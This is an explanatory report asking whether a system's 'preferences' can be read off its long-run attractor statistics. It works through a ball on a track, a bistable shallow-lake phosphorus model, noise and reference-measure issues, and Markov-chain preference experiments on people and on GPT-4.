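# Can a utility function be recovered from the attractor statistics of a dynamical system?

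## What it would mean to read a utility function off long-run behaviour

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that someone prefers. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines, perhaps with some randomness, how its state changes next, such as a lake or a computer running a program. Many dynamical systems settle into a few recurring states from a wide range of starting points. Some people who study optimization have asked whether the frequencies of those states amount to a utility function, so that an observer could work out what a system "prefers" by counting how often it ends up in each one.

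Economists have long inferred utility from behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the practice to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, who took preferences as basic and derived utilities from them. Much of the difficulty in applying this approach to a ball is that a ball, unlike their subjects, doesn't choose between things.

### Flint's definition and the ball with three holes

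In 2020 Alex Flint proposed defining an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't refer to minds or intentions. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated small corrections qualifies, because if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through, the later steps bring the estimate back to 1.414. A sealed building site with workers, materials and a blueprint also qualifies, because the workers will replace a wall that disappears. A satellite does not qualify, because a nudge leaves it in a different orbit permanently. Flint treated optimization as a matter of degree, measured by how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb and how large they can be.

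The definition sorts configurations into targets and everything else, but it doesn't rank the targets. If a valley has several hollows, they are all simply targets. The definition also has trouble with goals that have no end state. One early reader gave the example of someone who wants to travel as fast as possible. There is always a faster state to aim at, and the reader took this as a reason to define optimization by a rising utility function instead.

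The question of weights came up in the comments under Matt MacDermott's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a LessWrong post about finding a unit of optimization comparable to the bit in information theory. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of optimization, argued there that optimization needs only an ordering of states and that utility functions belong to agents. MacDermott was unsure, and gave the example of a ball rolling down a hill that gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one. MacDermott suggested that something like a utility function might be a sensible way to record these relative frequencies, but also saw that the procedure "gets a bit circular" if one defines utility by what the system typically does and then uses it to measure how strongly the system optimizes.

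Altair replied that the work had never required weights on the ordering. It also dealt only with deterministic systems, which follow a single trajectory from a given start, so there are no frequencies to explain. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because in Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* the analyst supplies the ordering, while MacDermott's suggestion was about recovering it from the system's behaviour.

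### Ranking outcomes and weighing them

Ordinal utility only ranks outcomes, so giving three outcomes the utilities 1, 2, 3 is equivalent to giving them 1, 2, 300. Cardinal utility also fixes how much better one outcome is than another, and choices between gambles require it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if someone's choices between gambles meet certain consistency conditions, they act as if maximizing the average of some utility function. Those choices determine the function except for its zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. As *Towards Measures of Optimisation* puts it, only ratios of differences in utility are real.

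Altair's illustration has five states ranked from A, the worst, to E, the best. An agent must choose between a 30% chance of B with a 70% chance of D, and a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of E. If the states are worth 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an expected value of 2.4. Raising E to 5 makes the second gamble better, and lowering it to 3.5 makes the first better. The ranking is the same in all three cases, so it can't settle the choice by itself. Altair concluded that an agent needs the numbers, while natural selection and gradient descent (which trains neural networks through small, repeated changes that reduce their error) do not, because neither has to compare gambles before taking a step.

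MacDermott's ball shows that long-run frequencies don't determine how outcomes compare with gambles between them. The ball lands in the large, medium and small holes in the proportions 10 to 5 to 1. If the holes' utilities are also 10, 5 and 1, an even gamble between the large and small holes is worth 5.5, more than the medium hole's 5. If the utilities are instead the natural logarithms of those numbers, 2.30, 1.61 and 0, the gamble is worth 1.15, less than the medium hole's 1.61. The ball never faces such a choice, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of utilities to the other.

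### The vocabulary, on a track with two holes

A ball on a track can illustrate most of the terms. The track is three metres long, with a wall at each end and two V-shaped holes. The wide hole takes up the first two metres and is one unit deep at its middle. The narrow hole takes up the last metre and is two units deep. Syrup covers the track, so the ball moves downhill at a speed proportional to the slope and stops at the bottom.

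The *state space* is the set of all configurations the system can be in, here the positions from 0 to 3 metres. The *drift* is the direction and speed at which the system moves from each state when there is no noise. On this track, the drift is always towards the bottom of the nearer hole, and it is four times as fast in the narrow hole because the sides are four times as steep. An *attractor* is a state or set of states that the system moves towards from nearby states and then stays in. The bottoms of the two holes are attractors, but an attractor can also be a cycle, like the regular swing of a pendulum clock. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the noiseless system ends up at that attractor. Its *basin share* is the fraction of starting states in that basin, under a stated way of drawing them. If the ball is equally likely to start anywhere on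 the track, the wide hole has a basin share of two thirds and the narrow hole one third.

The height of the track is a *potential* V, a function whose downhill slope gives the drift. Low potential corresponds to high utility, so U = −V. If the ridge between the holes has height 0, the bottom of the wide hole has utility 1 and the bottom of the narrow hole has utility 2. This system is a *gradient system*, meaning that its drift is entirely the downhill slope of a potential.

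Now let someone shake the track at random, with the same strength everywhere. The ball climbs out of one hole from time to time and falls into the other. Over a very long run the fraction of time it spends in each place approaches a fixed value, and these fractions make up the *stationary distribution*. For a gradient system with uniform noise of strength D, the density of time at position x is

p(x) ∝ exp(−V(x)/D).

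Adding this up over each hole shows that the time in the narrow hole divided by the time in the wide one is (e^(1/D) + 1)/4.

| Noise strength D | Time in the wide, shallow hole | Time in the narrow, deep hole |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 52% | 48% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.25 | 7% | 93% |

Under very strong shaking, the shares of time the ball spends in the two holes approach two thirds and one third, in proportion to the holes' widths. Under weak shaking, the shares depend almost entirely on depth. An observer who measures the time spent in each hole would therefore conclude that the ball prefers the wide hole at D = 1 and the narrow one at D = 0.5, even though the track is the same.

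However hard the shaking, in the long run the ball crosses the ridge from left to right as often as from right to left. This is *detailed balance*, meaning that every move from one state to another is as frequent as its reverse. A visitor wandering between three rooms arranged in a ring can break detailed balance. If the visitor goes clockwise two times in three and anticlockwise one time in three, each room gets a third of the visitor's time, but clockwise moves between any two rooms are twice as frequent as anticlockwise ones. This steady net circulation is a *probability current*, and it persists even though the stationary distribution does not change.

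These three rooms are a good test of Nate Showell's proposal that preferences are just facts about relative stability. The proposal came up in a discussion of agents whose beliefs help to bring about what they believe. A fixed point for such an agent is a belief that comes true when the agent holds it. Showell thought it redundant to describe the agent by both its fixed points and a utility function, and proposed replacing the preference ordering with a graph. The nodes would be the fixed points, the edges would be the agent's tendency to move between them, and missing edges would stand for options that the agent cannot compare. One would move through the ordering by repeatedly applying the table of transition probabilities, which in ordinary cases converges on the stationary distribution.

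This may work well for a system in detailed balance. On the ring of rooms, however, the two halves of the proposal conflict. The directions of movement put the second room above the first, the third above the second and the first above the third, while the stationary distribution makes all three equal. A reply in the same discussion raised a different doubt. Each fixed point in that setting is a probability distribution, so choosing among them is very close to choosing between gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory already covers.

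Circulation can also have no effect on the stationary distribution. Suppose someone stirs a round bowl of syrup with a ball in it. The ball's drift has an inward part, from the slope of the bowl, and a sideways part, from the stirring, and their sum is not the slope of any potential. If someone also shakes the bowl evenly, the stationary distribution is the same at every stirring speed, because the stirring only carries the ball around circles on which it was already equally likely to be at any point. A record of how long the ball spends in each place would therefore not reveal the stirring.

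A blog post on the theory of optimization, *dynamical systems 1* (2015), asked what function a given dynamical system optimizes. It found a clear answer when the drift is the downhill slope of a convex function, one with a single valley, but there was no general theory for other systems. Economics has a precise counterpart. *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization* (2024) considers a consumer who knows only which directions are improvements from the current position and moves accordingly. The consumer reaches a stopping point under every method of improvement exactly when two conditions hold. The weak weak axiom is a relaxed version of the rule that choices must not contradict one another. Ville's axiom excludes closed loops along which every step looks like an improvement. When both hold, the consumer behaves as if maximizing a utility function. A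 consumer who violates either condition may keep adjusting forever.

### Four candidates for the recovered function

The simplest candidate is the basin share, or its logarithm. It requires many starts but no noise, and it is the natural reading of MacDermott's example. On the track, it ranks the wide hole first. It does not depend on depth, so making the narrow hole ten times deeper would leave its basin share at one third.

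The logarithm of the stationary distribution is a better guide to utility on this track. From the formula above, D ln p(x) = −V(x) + constant, which is the utility function up to a choice of zero. If the observer does not know D, the unit is also undetermined. Von Neumann and Morgenstern leave the same two choices open. The logarithm has to be taken of the density at each point, because the total time in each hole depends on the hole's width as well as its depth, which is why the ranking in the table reverses. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* discusses the same relation in the opposite direction, drawing on work by John Wentworth, who started with a utility function u and turned it into probabilities with a softmax, which makes each outcome's probability proportional to an exponential of its utility (2^u in the post, which works in base 2). Doubling every utility makes this distribution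 more sharply peaked, and so does halving the noise on the track, so an observer cannot tell from the peaks alone whether a system has strong preferences or little noise.

A *Lyapunov function* is a function of the state that never rises along the noiseless motion and strictly decreases outside the attractors. The height of the track is one such function. There are many others, because no noiseless path leads from one hole to the other, so a Lyapunov function can have any depth in each. A function that makes the wide hole five units deep and leaves the narrow one at two is still a Lyapunov function for the original ball, but it reverses the ranking of the holes. A Lyapunov function therefore gives the direction of motion inside each basin but does not compare attractors.

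The last candidate is the *quasi-potential*, the least noise-driven effort needed to reach a state from an attractor. It replaces the potential when the drift is not a pure slope. On the track, in suitable units, reaching the ridge takes one unit of effort from the bottom of the wide hole and two from the bottom of the narrow one, so the quasi-potential agrees with the height. It is useful in systems with stirring, where there is no height to measure and one has to find the easiest noisy path out. It describes behaviour under weak noise, which is also when the deep hole wins in the table.

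### Why frequencies need a baseline

A probability density depends on the units in which someone measures the state, and not only in its numbers: the location of its peak can change. Take square patches of moss whose side x lies between 0 and 1 metre, and suppose that the density of side lengths is p(x) = 6x(1 − x). The peak is at half a metre. A second observer records the area y = x² of the same patches. Both must assign the same probability to the same small group of patches, so the density of areas is

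q(y) = p(x) · |dx/dy| = 6x(1 − x)/(2x) = 3(1 − √y).

This density is highest at y = 0. If utility is the logarithm of the density, the first observer concludes that the moss most prefers a side of half a metre, while the second concludes that it most prefers a size of zero.

Basin shares have the same weakness. Suppose that square patches start with sides of up to one metre, and that those with sides under half a metre die out while larger ones spread. Extinction has a basin share of one half if all starting side lengths are equally likely, but one quarter if all starting areas are equally likely.

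The remedy is to compare frequencies against a baseline, called a *reference measure*, such as how often the system would be in each state if nothing were being optimized. If the baseline has density m(x), a change of units multiplies both p and m by |dx/dy|. This factor cancels in p/m, so ln(p/m) is the same for both observers of the moss. The formula for the stationary distribution on the track implicitly used a baseline that was uniform in metres. A finite list of attractors also needs a baseline, since counting each hole as one state is already a choice of baseline.

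Choosing the baseline is harder. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* presents Eliezer Yudkowsky's measure of optimization as the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one reached. Reaching the second best of eight equally likely outcomes therefore scores two bits. One commenter objected that finding the default distribution is "the entire problem", because someone has to know beforehand that a taco is a likely outcome in Berkeley and an unlikely one in a desert. Altair's draft partly concedes this, using the example of space probes that land on a fog-covered planet and unexpectedly roll into clusters. The clusters are surprising only to people who cannot see the planet's craters, and Altair concludes that there is not always an objective way to measure optimization.

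The choice of default probabilities can reverse which agent scores higher. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, which came out of the 2024 AI Safety Camp, compares two agents. One reaches the best state or the third best with equal probability. The other reaches the second best 99% of the time and otherwise the fourth. A ranking of states isn't enough to determine which agent does better, so the post considers turning ranks into numbers with Yudkowsky's formula. If there are only four states, all equally likely by default, the first agent averages 1.21 bits and the second 0.99. With the same agents and ranking, but default probabilities of 40%, 5%, 45% and 10% from best to worst, the first averages 0.74 bits and the second 1.14.

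### Four tests, and the objections behind them

Whatever a system does, an observer can declare that the states it ended in were its targets all along. Flint answered that most systems have no target set, because after a disturbance they go somewhere else. The critic replied that the observer could then expand the set to include every place a disturbance might send the system, unless the set must also be small or simple to describe. *Defining optimization*, a page in the wiki of the research group Dovetail, compares this with the familiar point that any sequence of choices maximizes some utility function. According to the page, the problem is not serious and a good definition should clear it up. Some versions of a recovered utility function can also give every system a goal, and the corresponding test for them is uniqueness. Two careful observers with the same data should arrive at the same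 function, apart from harmless changes (any relabelling that keeps the order if the utility is ordinal, or a new zero and unit if it is cardinal), and the Lyapunov function of the ball does not meet this requirement.

Another reader pointed out that one can add dummy dimensions to any state space and have them reset to zero after each step. Adding ten on-off switches that always reset makes the basin 1,024 times larger but leaves the target the same size, so an unremarkable system looks like a powerful optimizer. Basin shares stay the same in this case, because every basin grows by the same factor, but the moss example shows that other redescriptions can change them. A second test is therefore whether the function stays the same when someone changes the description of the system or the strength of its noise. Time spent in each hole fails this test because it changes with the noise, as the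 table shows. The height of the track passes if the observer knows the noise and the baseline.

The third test is whether the function ranks attractors consistently, so that all the pairwise comparisons fit into a single order. If the comparisons come from the direction of movement, the three rooms fail this test because the comparisons form a loop. A loop needs at least three attractors, so a system with only two stable states cannot fail in this way.

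The last test is whether the utility function predicts behaviour in new circumstances. An example that goes back to Ramana Kumar shows why this test is needed. If there is a large black hole in the middle of a galaxy, matter from a wide region will tend to end up in a small one, which raises the question of whether the galaxy is optimizing for a very large black hole. *Defining optimization* allows attractors to count as optimizers, though boring ones, and focuses on agents. Even if the galaxy counts, we can still ask what a utility function would add to the law of gravity. If it only restates where the matter went, it is circular in the way that worried MacDermott. To avoid this, an observer has to fit the function in one situation and then test its predictions in another.

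Flint's examples include a change that would test the recovered utility function. In one valley, a ball rolls to the bottom on its own. In another, a robot has the goal of getting the ball there. An observer who watches only undisturbed runs will assign the highest utility to the bottom in both valleys. If someone then puts a barrier across each slope, the first ball stops behind it, although the recovered function predicts that it will reach the bottom. In the second valley, the robot lifts the ball over the barrier, and the prediction holds.

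## A lake with two stable states: the case where recovery works

A shallow lake can stay clear or murky for years, depending largely on how much phosphorus is in the water. Nolting and Abbott (2015) used a model of such a lake in *Balls, cups, and quasi-potentials* to ask which of its two states is more stable. The model has one variable and equally strong noise everywhere, so it is about the easiest case for recovering a potential from long-run behaviour.

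The model follows the phosphorus concentration x:

dx/dt = c − sx + r·x^q/(x₀^q + x^q).

Phosphorus flows in at rate c. It leaves at rate sx as it settles, washes out or ends up in plants on the lake bed. The last term is recycling from the bed, which is slight at low concentrations, climbs steeply around x₀ and levels off at r. Nolting and Abbott took their parameter values from Guttal and Jayaprakash (2007), in *Impact of noise on bistable ecological systems*, and with these values the equation becomes

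dx/dt = 0.53 − x + x⁸/(1 + x⁸).

The concentration x stays constant when it equals inflow plus recycling, which happens at three values. In the clear state, recycling adds only 0.007 to the inflow, so x = 0.537. In the murky state, it adds 0.961, so x = 1.491. At the third value, x = 0.971, any small disturbance grows. This point, the saddle, separates the two basins. Without noise, a lake that starts below it becomes clear and one that starts above it becomes murky.

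A system that moves along a line always has a potential, because one can add up the drift from point to point. Nolting and Abbott call this potential U, but this report calls it V, as it did for the track. If V is set to 0 at the murky state, it is 0.011 at the clear state and 0.047 at the saddle. The murky state has the lower potential of the two stable states, so it ranks first under the convention that low potential means high utility.

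### From the drift to the histogram and back

To represent erratic inflow, Nolting and Abbott added noise of strength σ. Over a short time Δt it changes the concentration by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²Δt, whatever the state of the lake. If f is the drift and p the density of time at each concentration, the net flow of probability past a point x is

J(x) = f(x)p(x) − (σ²/2)p′(x).

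The first term is what the drift carries past x. The second is the spreading effect of noise, which moves probability from crowded concentrations to emptier ones. In the long run p stops changing, so J must be the same at every x, and because nothing flows in or out at the ends of the range, J is zero. Since f = −V′, this leaves p′/p = −2V′/σ², and integrating gives

p(x) ∝ exp(−2V(x)/σ²).

This is the formula from the track, with σ²/2 in place of D. Physicists call it the Boltzmann form. It holds for gradient systems with any number of variables. In *Kramers' law*, Berglund (2011) names it and detailed balance as the two properties that make such systems easy to analyse.

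Taking logarithms reverses the calculation:

V(x) = −(σ²/2) ln p(x) + constant.

As on the track, this gives an observer who knows σ the whole potential, apart from its zero point. The histogram alone does not determine σ. If the drift and σ² both doubled, the lake would run through the same history at twice the speed and produce the same histogram. The observer can estimate σ from a record of x over time, because over very short intervals the noise changes x much more than the drift does, and the squared changes in x average σ²Δt.

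At σ = 0.2 the density at the murky state is exp(2 × 0.011/0.04), or about 1.7, times the density at the clear state. At σ = 0.1 it is about 9 times. The murky hollow is also slightly wider, so the lake spends 65% of its time above the saddle in the noisier case and 91% in the quieter one. The murky state has the higher density at both noise levels, but the ratio changes with σ, so the ratio alone does not measure how much "better" the murky state is. The difference in V does, and multiplying the logarithm of either density ratio by the matching σ²/2 recovers it as 0.011. An observer who used σ = 0.2 on data from the quieter lake would get 0.044.

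After fitting the potential V at σ = 0.2, we can also predict the ratio at σ = 0.1 without any data from the quieter lake. We can predict the effect of changing the inflow c too, provided we know that inflow simply adds to the drift. Cutting c by δ raises the potential at each concentration x by δx, so it raises the murky state more than the clear one. The two states become equally deep when c falls from 0.53 to about 0.518. The 0.011 difference in depth therefore determines how large a cut in inflow would cancel it, but it still gives no information about gambles.

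The peaks of the histogram fall exactly on the two stable states in this model, but that is not true in general. Abbott and Dakos (2020), in *Mapping the distinct origins of bimodality in a classic model*, simulated two competing species under random immigration and emigration. With some parameter values, each species can permanently exclude the other, and noise switches the system between these outcomes. With other values, coexistence is the only stable state, but noise can push the system close to an unstable state in which one species is alone. The system leaves that state slowly, which can produce a second peak. Both cases gave two peaks at similar, intermediate levels of noise. Abbott and Dakos concluded that observing a system's states isn't enough to establish how many stable states it has or where they are.

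### What the barrier adds

The shares of time in the two states do not determine how long each visit lasts. For weak noise, Kramers' formula gives the average wait before a clear lake turns murky:

T(clear → murky) ≈ 2π/√(V″(clear)·|V″(saddle)|) × exp(2[V(saddle) − V(clear)]/σ²).

The second derivatives V″ measure how sharply the potential curves at the bottom of the hollow and at the ridge. The exponent depends on the height of the barrier, which is 0.036 from the clear side and 0.047 from the murky side. Chemists knew the exponential part in the nineteenth century, and Hendrik Kramers and Henry Eyring later added the factor in front of it. According to Berglund, a full proof for systems with several variables came only in 2004.

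With the lake's numbers and σ = 0.1, a clear lake takes about 8,700 time units on average to turn murky, and a murky one takes about 84,000 to turn clear. (The time unit is how long phosphorus would take to fall to 37% of its level with no inflow or recycling.) At σ = 0.2 the formula gives 39 and 73, but these are rough. By Nolting and Abbott's rule of thumb, σ² should be much less than twice the barrier, and here σ² is 0.04 while twice the barrier is 0.072. The exact integral for the waiting time, which is available in one dimension, gives a little over 50 and a little over 90.

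Suppose the ridge were higher by 0.02 and the two hollows kept their shapes. At σ = 0.1, both waits would become about 55 times longer, but the shares of time in the two states would hardly change. The shares of time in each attractor therefore do not show the barrier's height. The full density does, because p at the saddle depends on the saddle's height, but data are scarcest there. At σ = 0.1, the density at the saddle is about 1/1,300 of the density at the clear state.

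The waits between switches also limit what an observer can learn in practice. Under weak noise they follow an exponential distribution, so a lake that has been clear for a long time is no more likely to switch than one that has just cleared. Someone who watches a clear lake for 1,000 time units at σ = 0.1 has about an 89% chance of seeing no switch. They would then probably conclude that the lake's only stable state is the clear one, which is the shallower of the two.

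### Three ways to rank the same two states

Nolting and Abbott cite a catalogue of 163 definitions of "stability" in ecology. The usual test is to push the system slightly and see how fast it returns. The rate of return is the slope of the drift at the resting state, called the eigenvalue. It is −0.899 at the clear state and −0.797 at the murky one, so a small disturbance dies away faster in the clear lake, which reverses the ranking by depth. The eigenvalue measures only the curvature at the bottom of a hollow, and continual noise carries the lake well away from the bottom. In Kramers' formula, sharper curvature there even shortens the average wait before the lake switches states, if the barrier stays the same height.

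The lake model does not define basin share. The clear state's basin runs from 0 to 0.971 and the murky state's from 0.971 upwards without limit, so each state's share depends on which starting concentrations one considers.

| Measure | Clear state | Murky state | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the potential (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0 | Murky |
| Speed of local recovery | 0.899 | 0.797 | Clear |
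| Distance to the saddle | 0.434 | 0.520 | Murky |
| Basin share, starts spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 | 65% | 35% | Clear |
| Basin share, starts spread evenly from 0 to 3 | 32% | 68% | Murky |

Even within a fixed range, the clear state's share depends on how starting concentrations are distributed. If they lie between 0.1 and 10, the clear state gets 9% of them when all concentrations are equally likely and 49% when their logarithms are equally likely. Formal definitions make these choices explicit. *Resilience of dynamical systems* (2021) measures a basin within a "region of interest" that the analyst supplies, and *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (Morr, Kuehn and Datseris, 2025) defines the share under a probability distribution of starting points that represents the disturbances one expects. Basin share therefore depends on the assumed starting points as well as the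 lake, but it can still be a good answer to a practical question, such as how likely a lake is to recover after a single large spill.

A large basin doesn't imply resistance to noise either. *On the Strength of Attractors in a High-dimensional System* describes attractors with fairly large basins that the system can leave under even the weakest noise, because the system's path runs close to the edge of the basin. Nolting and Abbott also built a two-variable gradient system whose parameters can be set so that either state scores higher on any combination of depth, local recovery and distance to the edge. Of these three, depth is the right measure for the share of time spent in each state under continual weak noise, at least while the noise is equally strong everywhere.

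### Landauer's blowtorch

In 1975 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed how much depends on that last condition. Imagine a particle in a landscape with two hollows, and heat only a stretch of the slope between the deeper hollow and the ridge. The particle now climbs out of the deeper hollow more easily, so the shallower one gains a larger share of its time. Bekele, Rajesh and colleagues, in *Effect of Landauer's blowtorch on the equilibration rate in a bistable potential*, give the stationary density when the temperature T varies from place to place:

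p(x) ∝ (1/T(x)) exp(−∫V′(x)/T(x) dx).

In the lake, σ²/2 corresponds to T. Nolting and Abbott kept the lake's noise uniform, but their potentials are enough to work out an example of our own. Let σ be 0.2 below the saddle and 0.25 above it, and leave the drift alone. In the Itô convention, where the size of each random step depends on the state at the start of the step, σ²p has no jump at the saddle. Measured from there, the densities are in proportion to

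- clear: (1/0.04) × exp(2 × 0.036/0.04) ≈ 151
- murky: (1/0.0625) × exp(2 × 0.047/0.0625) ≈ 72.

The probability density is now about twice as high at the clear state as at the murky one, and the lake spends 61% of its time below the saddle instead of 35%. An observer who assumed σ = 0.2 throughout would place the clear state 0.015 below the murky one, when it is 0.011 above.

Part of this reversal comes from the factor 1/T, whose form physicists have disputed. Bekele and colleagues use 1/T, following a derivation by Nico van Kampen, but they report that Landauer also argued for 1/√T under some physical conditions. With 1/√T, the clear state would still lead by a factor of 1.7.

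A more local change avoids the dispute. Suppose σ doubles to 0.4 between concentrations of 1.1 and 1.3, on the slope between the murky state and the saddle, and stays at 0.2 everywhere else. Under uniform noise the lake spends only about 9% of its time in this stretch. The potential rises by 0.027 across it, so doubling σ cuts its contribution to the exponent from 1.33 to 0.33. This drop of 1.00 exceeds the murky state's lead of 0.55, so the probability density at the clear state becomes about one and a half times that at the murky state. The factor in front of the exponential doesn't affect this ratio because σ is the same at both states. The depths, the eigenvalues and the noise near both states are unchanged, so no measurement close to the two states could show why the ranking reversed.

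Uneven noise can also work in the other direction. *Non-equilibrium lifetimes of DNA under electronic current in a molecular junction* (2025) modelled a DNA molecule carrying an electric current and found that uneven noise shortened the junction's lifetime above 0.5 volts but lengthened it between 0.2 and 0.5 volts. If the particle can move around a loop instead of along a line, uneven noise can also break detailed balance. *Fundamental aspects of steady-state conversion of heat to work at the nanoscale* (2016) describes a motor that uses this effect to move a particle through a repeating landscape with alternating hot and cold stretches.

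On a line, an observer who knows the noise at every concentration can still recover the drift. Setting the flow J to zero gives

f(x) = (σ²(x)p(x))′/(2p(x)).

But for any smooth noise profile σ(x), this formula gives a drift that would generate the same p. Even with one variable, p depends on both the drift and the noise, so an observer needs separate information about one to recover the other. The same problem arises in neural networks, where training noise varies with the network's state.

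### A lake whose managers have a stated objective

Koutsimpela and Loulakis (2023), in *On the optimally controlled stochastic shallow lake*, studied a related lake whose users do have a utility function. At each moment they release an amount of phosphorus u and receive ln u − cx², where c is now the weight they put on pollution. The first term is their gain from releasing phosphorus, for example through farming, and the second is their loss from having it in the water. They choose u to maximize the expected total over time, with later benefits counting for less.

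The noise in this lake is proportional to the concentration x. Koutsimpela and Loulakis looked for peaks in both the density p(x) and the product σx·p(x). Changing the variable, for example from the concentration to its logarithm, can move a peak in p, as with the side and area of the moss patches. It doesn't move a peak in the product, because the change divides the density at each point by the same factor that multiplies the noise. Using the product amounts to comparing the density with a reference measure set by the noise, proportional to 1/(σx).

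For one set of parameters with two stable states, the managed lake is murky most of the time when the noise is weak. The pollution term in the users' objective always favours cleaner water, and the best total they can expect is higher from every cleaner starting point. The lake is murky because the users also value what they gain from releasing phosphorus. A histogram of x does not record that gain, so an observer might wrongly infer from it that the users prefer murky water.

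As the noise increases, the most common concentrations fall, although extremely polluted states also become more likely. The users' objective stays the same, but their best policy depends on the noise, so the drift also changes with σ. A potential fitted to the managed lake at one noise level would therefore not predict its behaviour at another, whereas a potential fitted to the lake without managers would.

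## Chains of choices built to reveal preferences

A histogram of phosphorus did not reveal the utility function of the managed lake's users, but psychologists have designed an experiment in which the logarithm of a histogram is supposed to be the subject's utility function. The subject chooses between two options, keeps the chosen one, and compares it with a new one, repeatedly. The histogram records how long each option spends as the current choice. Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People* (2007), worked out the conditions under which this time measures how highly the subject rates the option. A Markov chain is a random sequence in which the next state depends only on the present one, and Monte Carlo methods study a distribution by drawing random samples from it. Statisticians normally program a computer to accept or reject each new state, but in this experiment the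 subject decides.

### From Luce's rule to detailed balance

Give each option x a weight w(x) = exp(U(x)), where U is its utility. Luce's ratio rule, a standard model of human choice, gives the probability of choosing y when the alternative is x:

P(y over x) = w(y)/(w(x) + w(y)).

An option with twice the weight of its rival therefore wins two times in three. Statisticians call this formula the Barker acceptance function, which A. A. Barker used in 1965 to simulate a plasma. The method also requires symmetric proposals, so the probability q(y|x) that the experimenter offers y when the current option is x must equal q(x|y).

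The chain moves from x to y when the experimenter offers y and the subject takes it, which has probability q(y|x)·w(y)/(w(x) + w(y)). Now suppose that the subject holds each option a fraction p(x) = w(x)/Z of the time, where Z is the sum of all the weights. The frequency of moves from x to y is then

p(x)·q(y|x)·w(y)/(w(x) + w(y)) = (q(y|x)/Z) · w(x)w(y)/(w(x) + w(y)).

Swapping x and y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so moves from y to x are as frequent as moves from x to y, a condition called detailed balance. Each option's probability therefore stays the same from step to step, which makes p a stationary distribution. If the subject can eventually get from any option to any other, p is the only stationary distribution, and the chain approaches it from any starting option. The long-run frequencies are then proportional to exp(U(x)), so U(x) = ln p(x) + constant.

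In an example with three options A, B and C, weighted 1, 2 and 4, the experimenter is equally likely to offer either of the two options other than the current one.

| Current option | Moves to A | Moves to B | Moves to C | Keeps current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (weight 1) | – | 1/3 | 2/5 | 4/15 |
| B (weight 2) | 1/6 | – | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C (weight 4) | 1/10 | 1/6 | – | 11/15 |

In 2,100 trials the subject holds A about 300 times, B 600 times and C 1,200 times, in proportion to the weights. The subject moves about 100 times in each direction between A and B, 120 between A and C, and 200 between B and C. The recovered utilities are 0, 0.69 and 1.39, so B is exactly halfway between A and C.

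As with the ball and its three holes, these numbers don't determine how B compares with an even gamble between A and C. Luce's rule also doesn't settle whether utility is the weight or its logarithm. In *Uncovering mental representations with Markov chain Monte Carlo*, Sanborn, Griffiths and Shiffrin (2010) apply the method to any non-negative function over a set of objects, including choice utilities. If the weights are the utilities, the step from B to C is twice the step from A to B, but the subject's choices are the same under either definition.

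### How decisive the subject is, and what the experimenter offers

Luce's rule may hold because people judge each option with some error. If a subject adds a random error to the log weight of each option and picks the higher total, the rule follows exactly when the errors have a skewed distribution called the Gumbel distribution. Sanborn and colleagues cite experiments in which the rule fits choices between two options well, but it seems to do worse with more than two. Motivated people can also be more decisive than the rule predicts. Raising every weight to a power γ allows for this, and makes the long-run frequencies proportional to w(x)^γ. At γ = 2, the subject in the example holds A, B and C for 5%, 19% and 76% of the time. The ranking is the same and B is still halfway between the others on the logarithmic scale, but the gaps between them have doubled. An observer who doesn't know γ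 therefore can't determine the unit of the scale, just as one who doesn't know how hard someone is shaking the track can't.

A subject who always takes the better option soon reaches C and stays there, so the long-run frequencies show only that C is best. If the experimenter offers only small variations on the current option, the subject can also get stuck at an option that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

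How often the subject holds each option depends on the offers as well as the choices. Suppose the experimenter draws each new option from a fixed list, offering A and B 40% of the time each and C 20%. The frequency of each option is then proportional to its weight multiplied by how often it is offered, so the subject holds B and C equally often, at 40% each, despite rating C twice as highly as B. With a continuous range of options, even symmetric offers depend on the choice of units. As with the moss patches, offers that are symmetric in side length are not symmetric in area. The offers therefore act as the reference measure, which the experimenter, unlike an observer of a lake, knows.

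### Fish, colours and gambles

Sanborn and Griffiths first tested the method where they knew the right answer. They taught people to distinguish farmed fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, whose heights were spread evenly. The subjects then repeatedly chose which of two fish came from the farm, so the weight of a height was its probability among farmed fish. Four groups learned different distributions, with averages of 3.66 or 4.72 cm and standard deviations of 0.13 or 0.31 cm. The chains recovered the averages well but tended to overestimate the spread, perhaps because the subjects misjudged heights or chose less decisively than Luce's rule predicts. Each subject completed three chains with different starting heights. The researchers excluded eight of the 50 subjects because their chains never crossed, a sign that the starting heights still mattered.

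Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 in place of a human subject in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, an early application to language models. They asked it whether the current colour or a new one better matched a strawberry, a lemon or one of four other objects. Each colour was given as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. Nine times in ten, the new colour was a small random step from the current one, and otherwise it came from anywhere in the colour space. For each object, they ran four chains of 500 choices and compared the results with colours that people had produced in an earlier study.

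On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap, the distance between GPT-4's colour distributions and people's ranged from 0.81 for lavender to 0.98 for grass. The chain came closer to people than three other ways of questioning GPT-4 for four of the six objects, but the distributions still overlapped little. Sparse data may account for some of the distance, since the comparison sorted each chain's 500 colours into 1,800 bins. The study also assumed Luce's rule, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only as far as a model's responses fit such assumptions.

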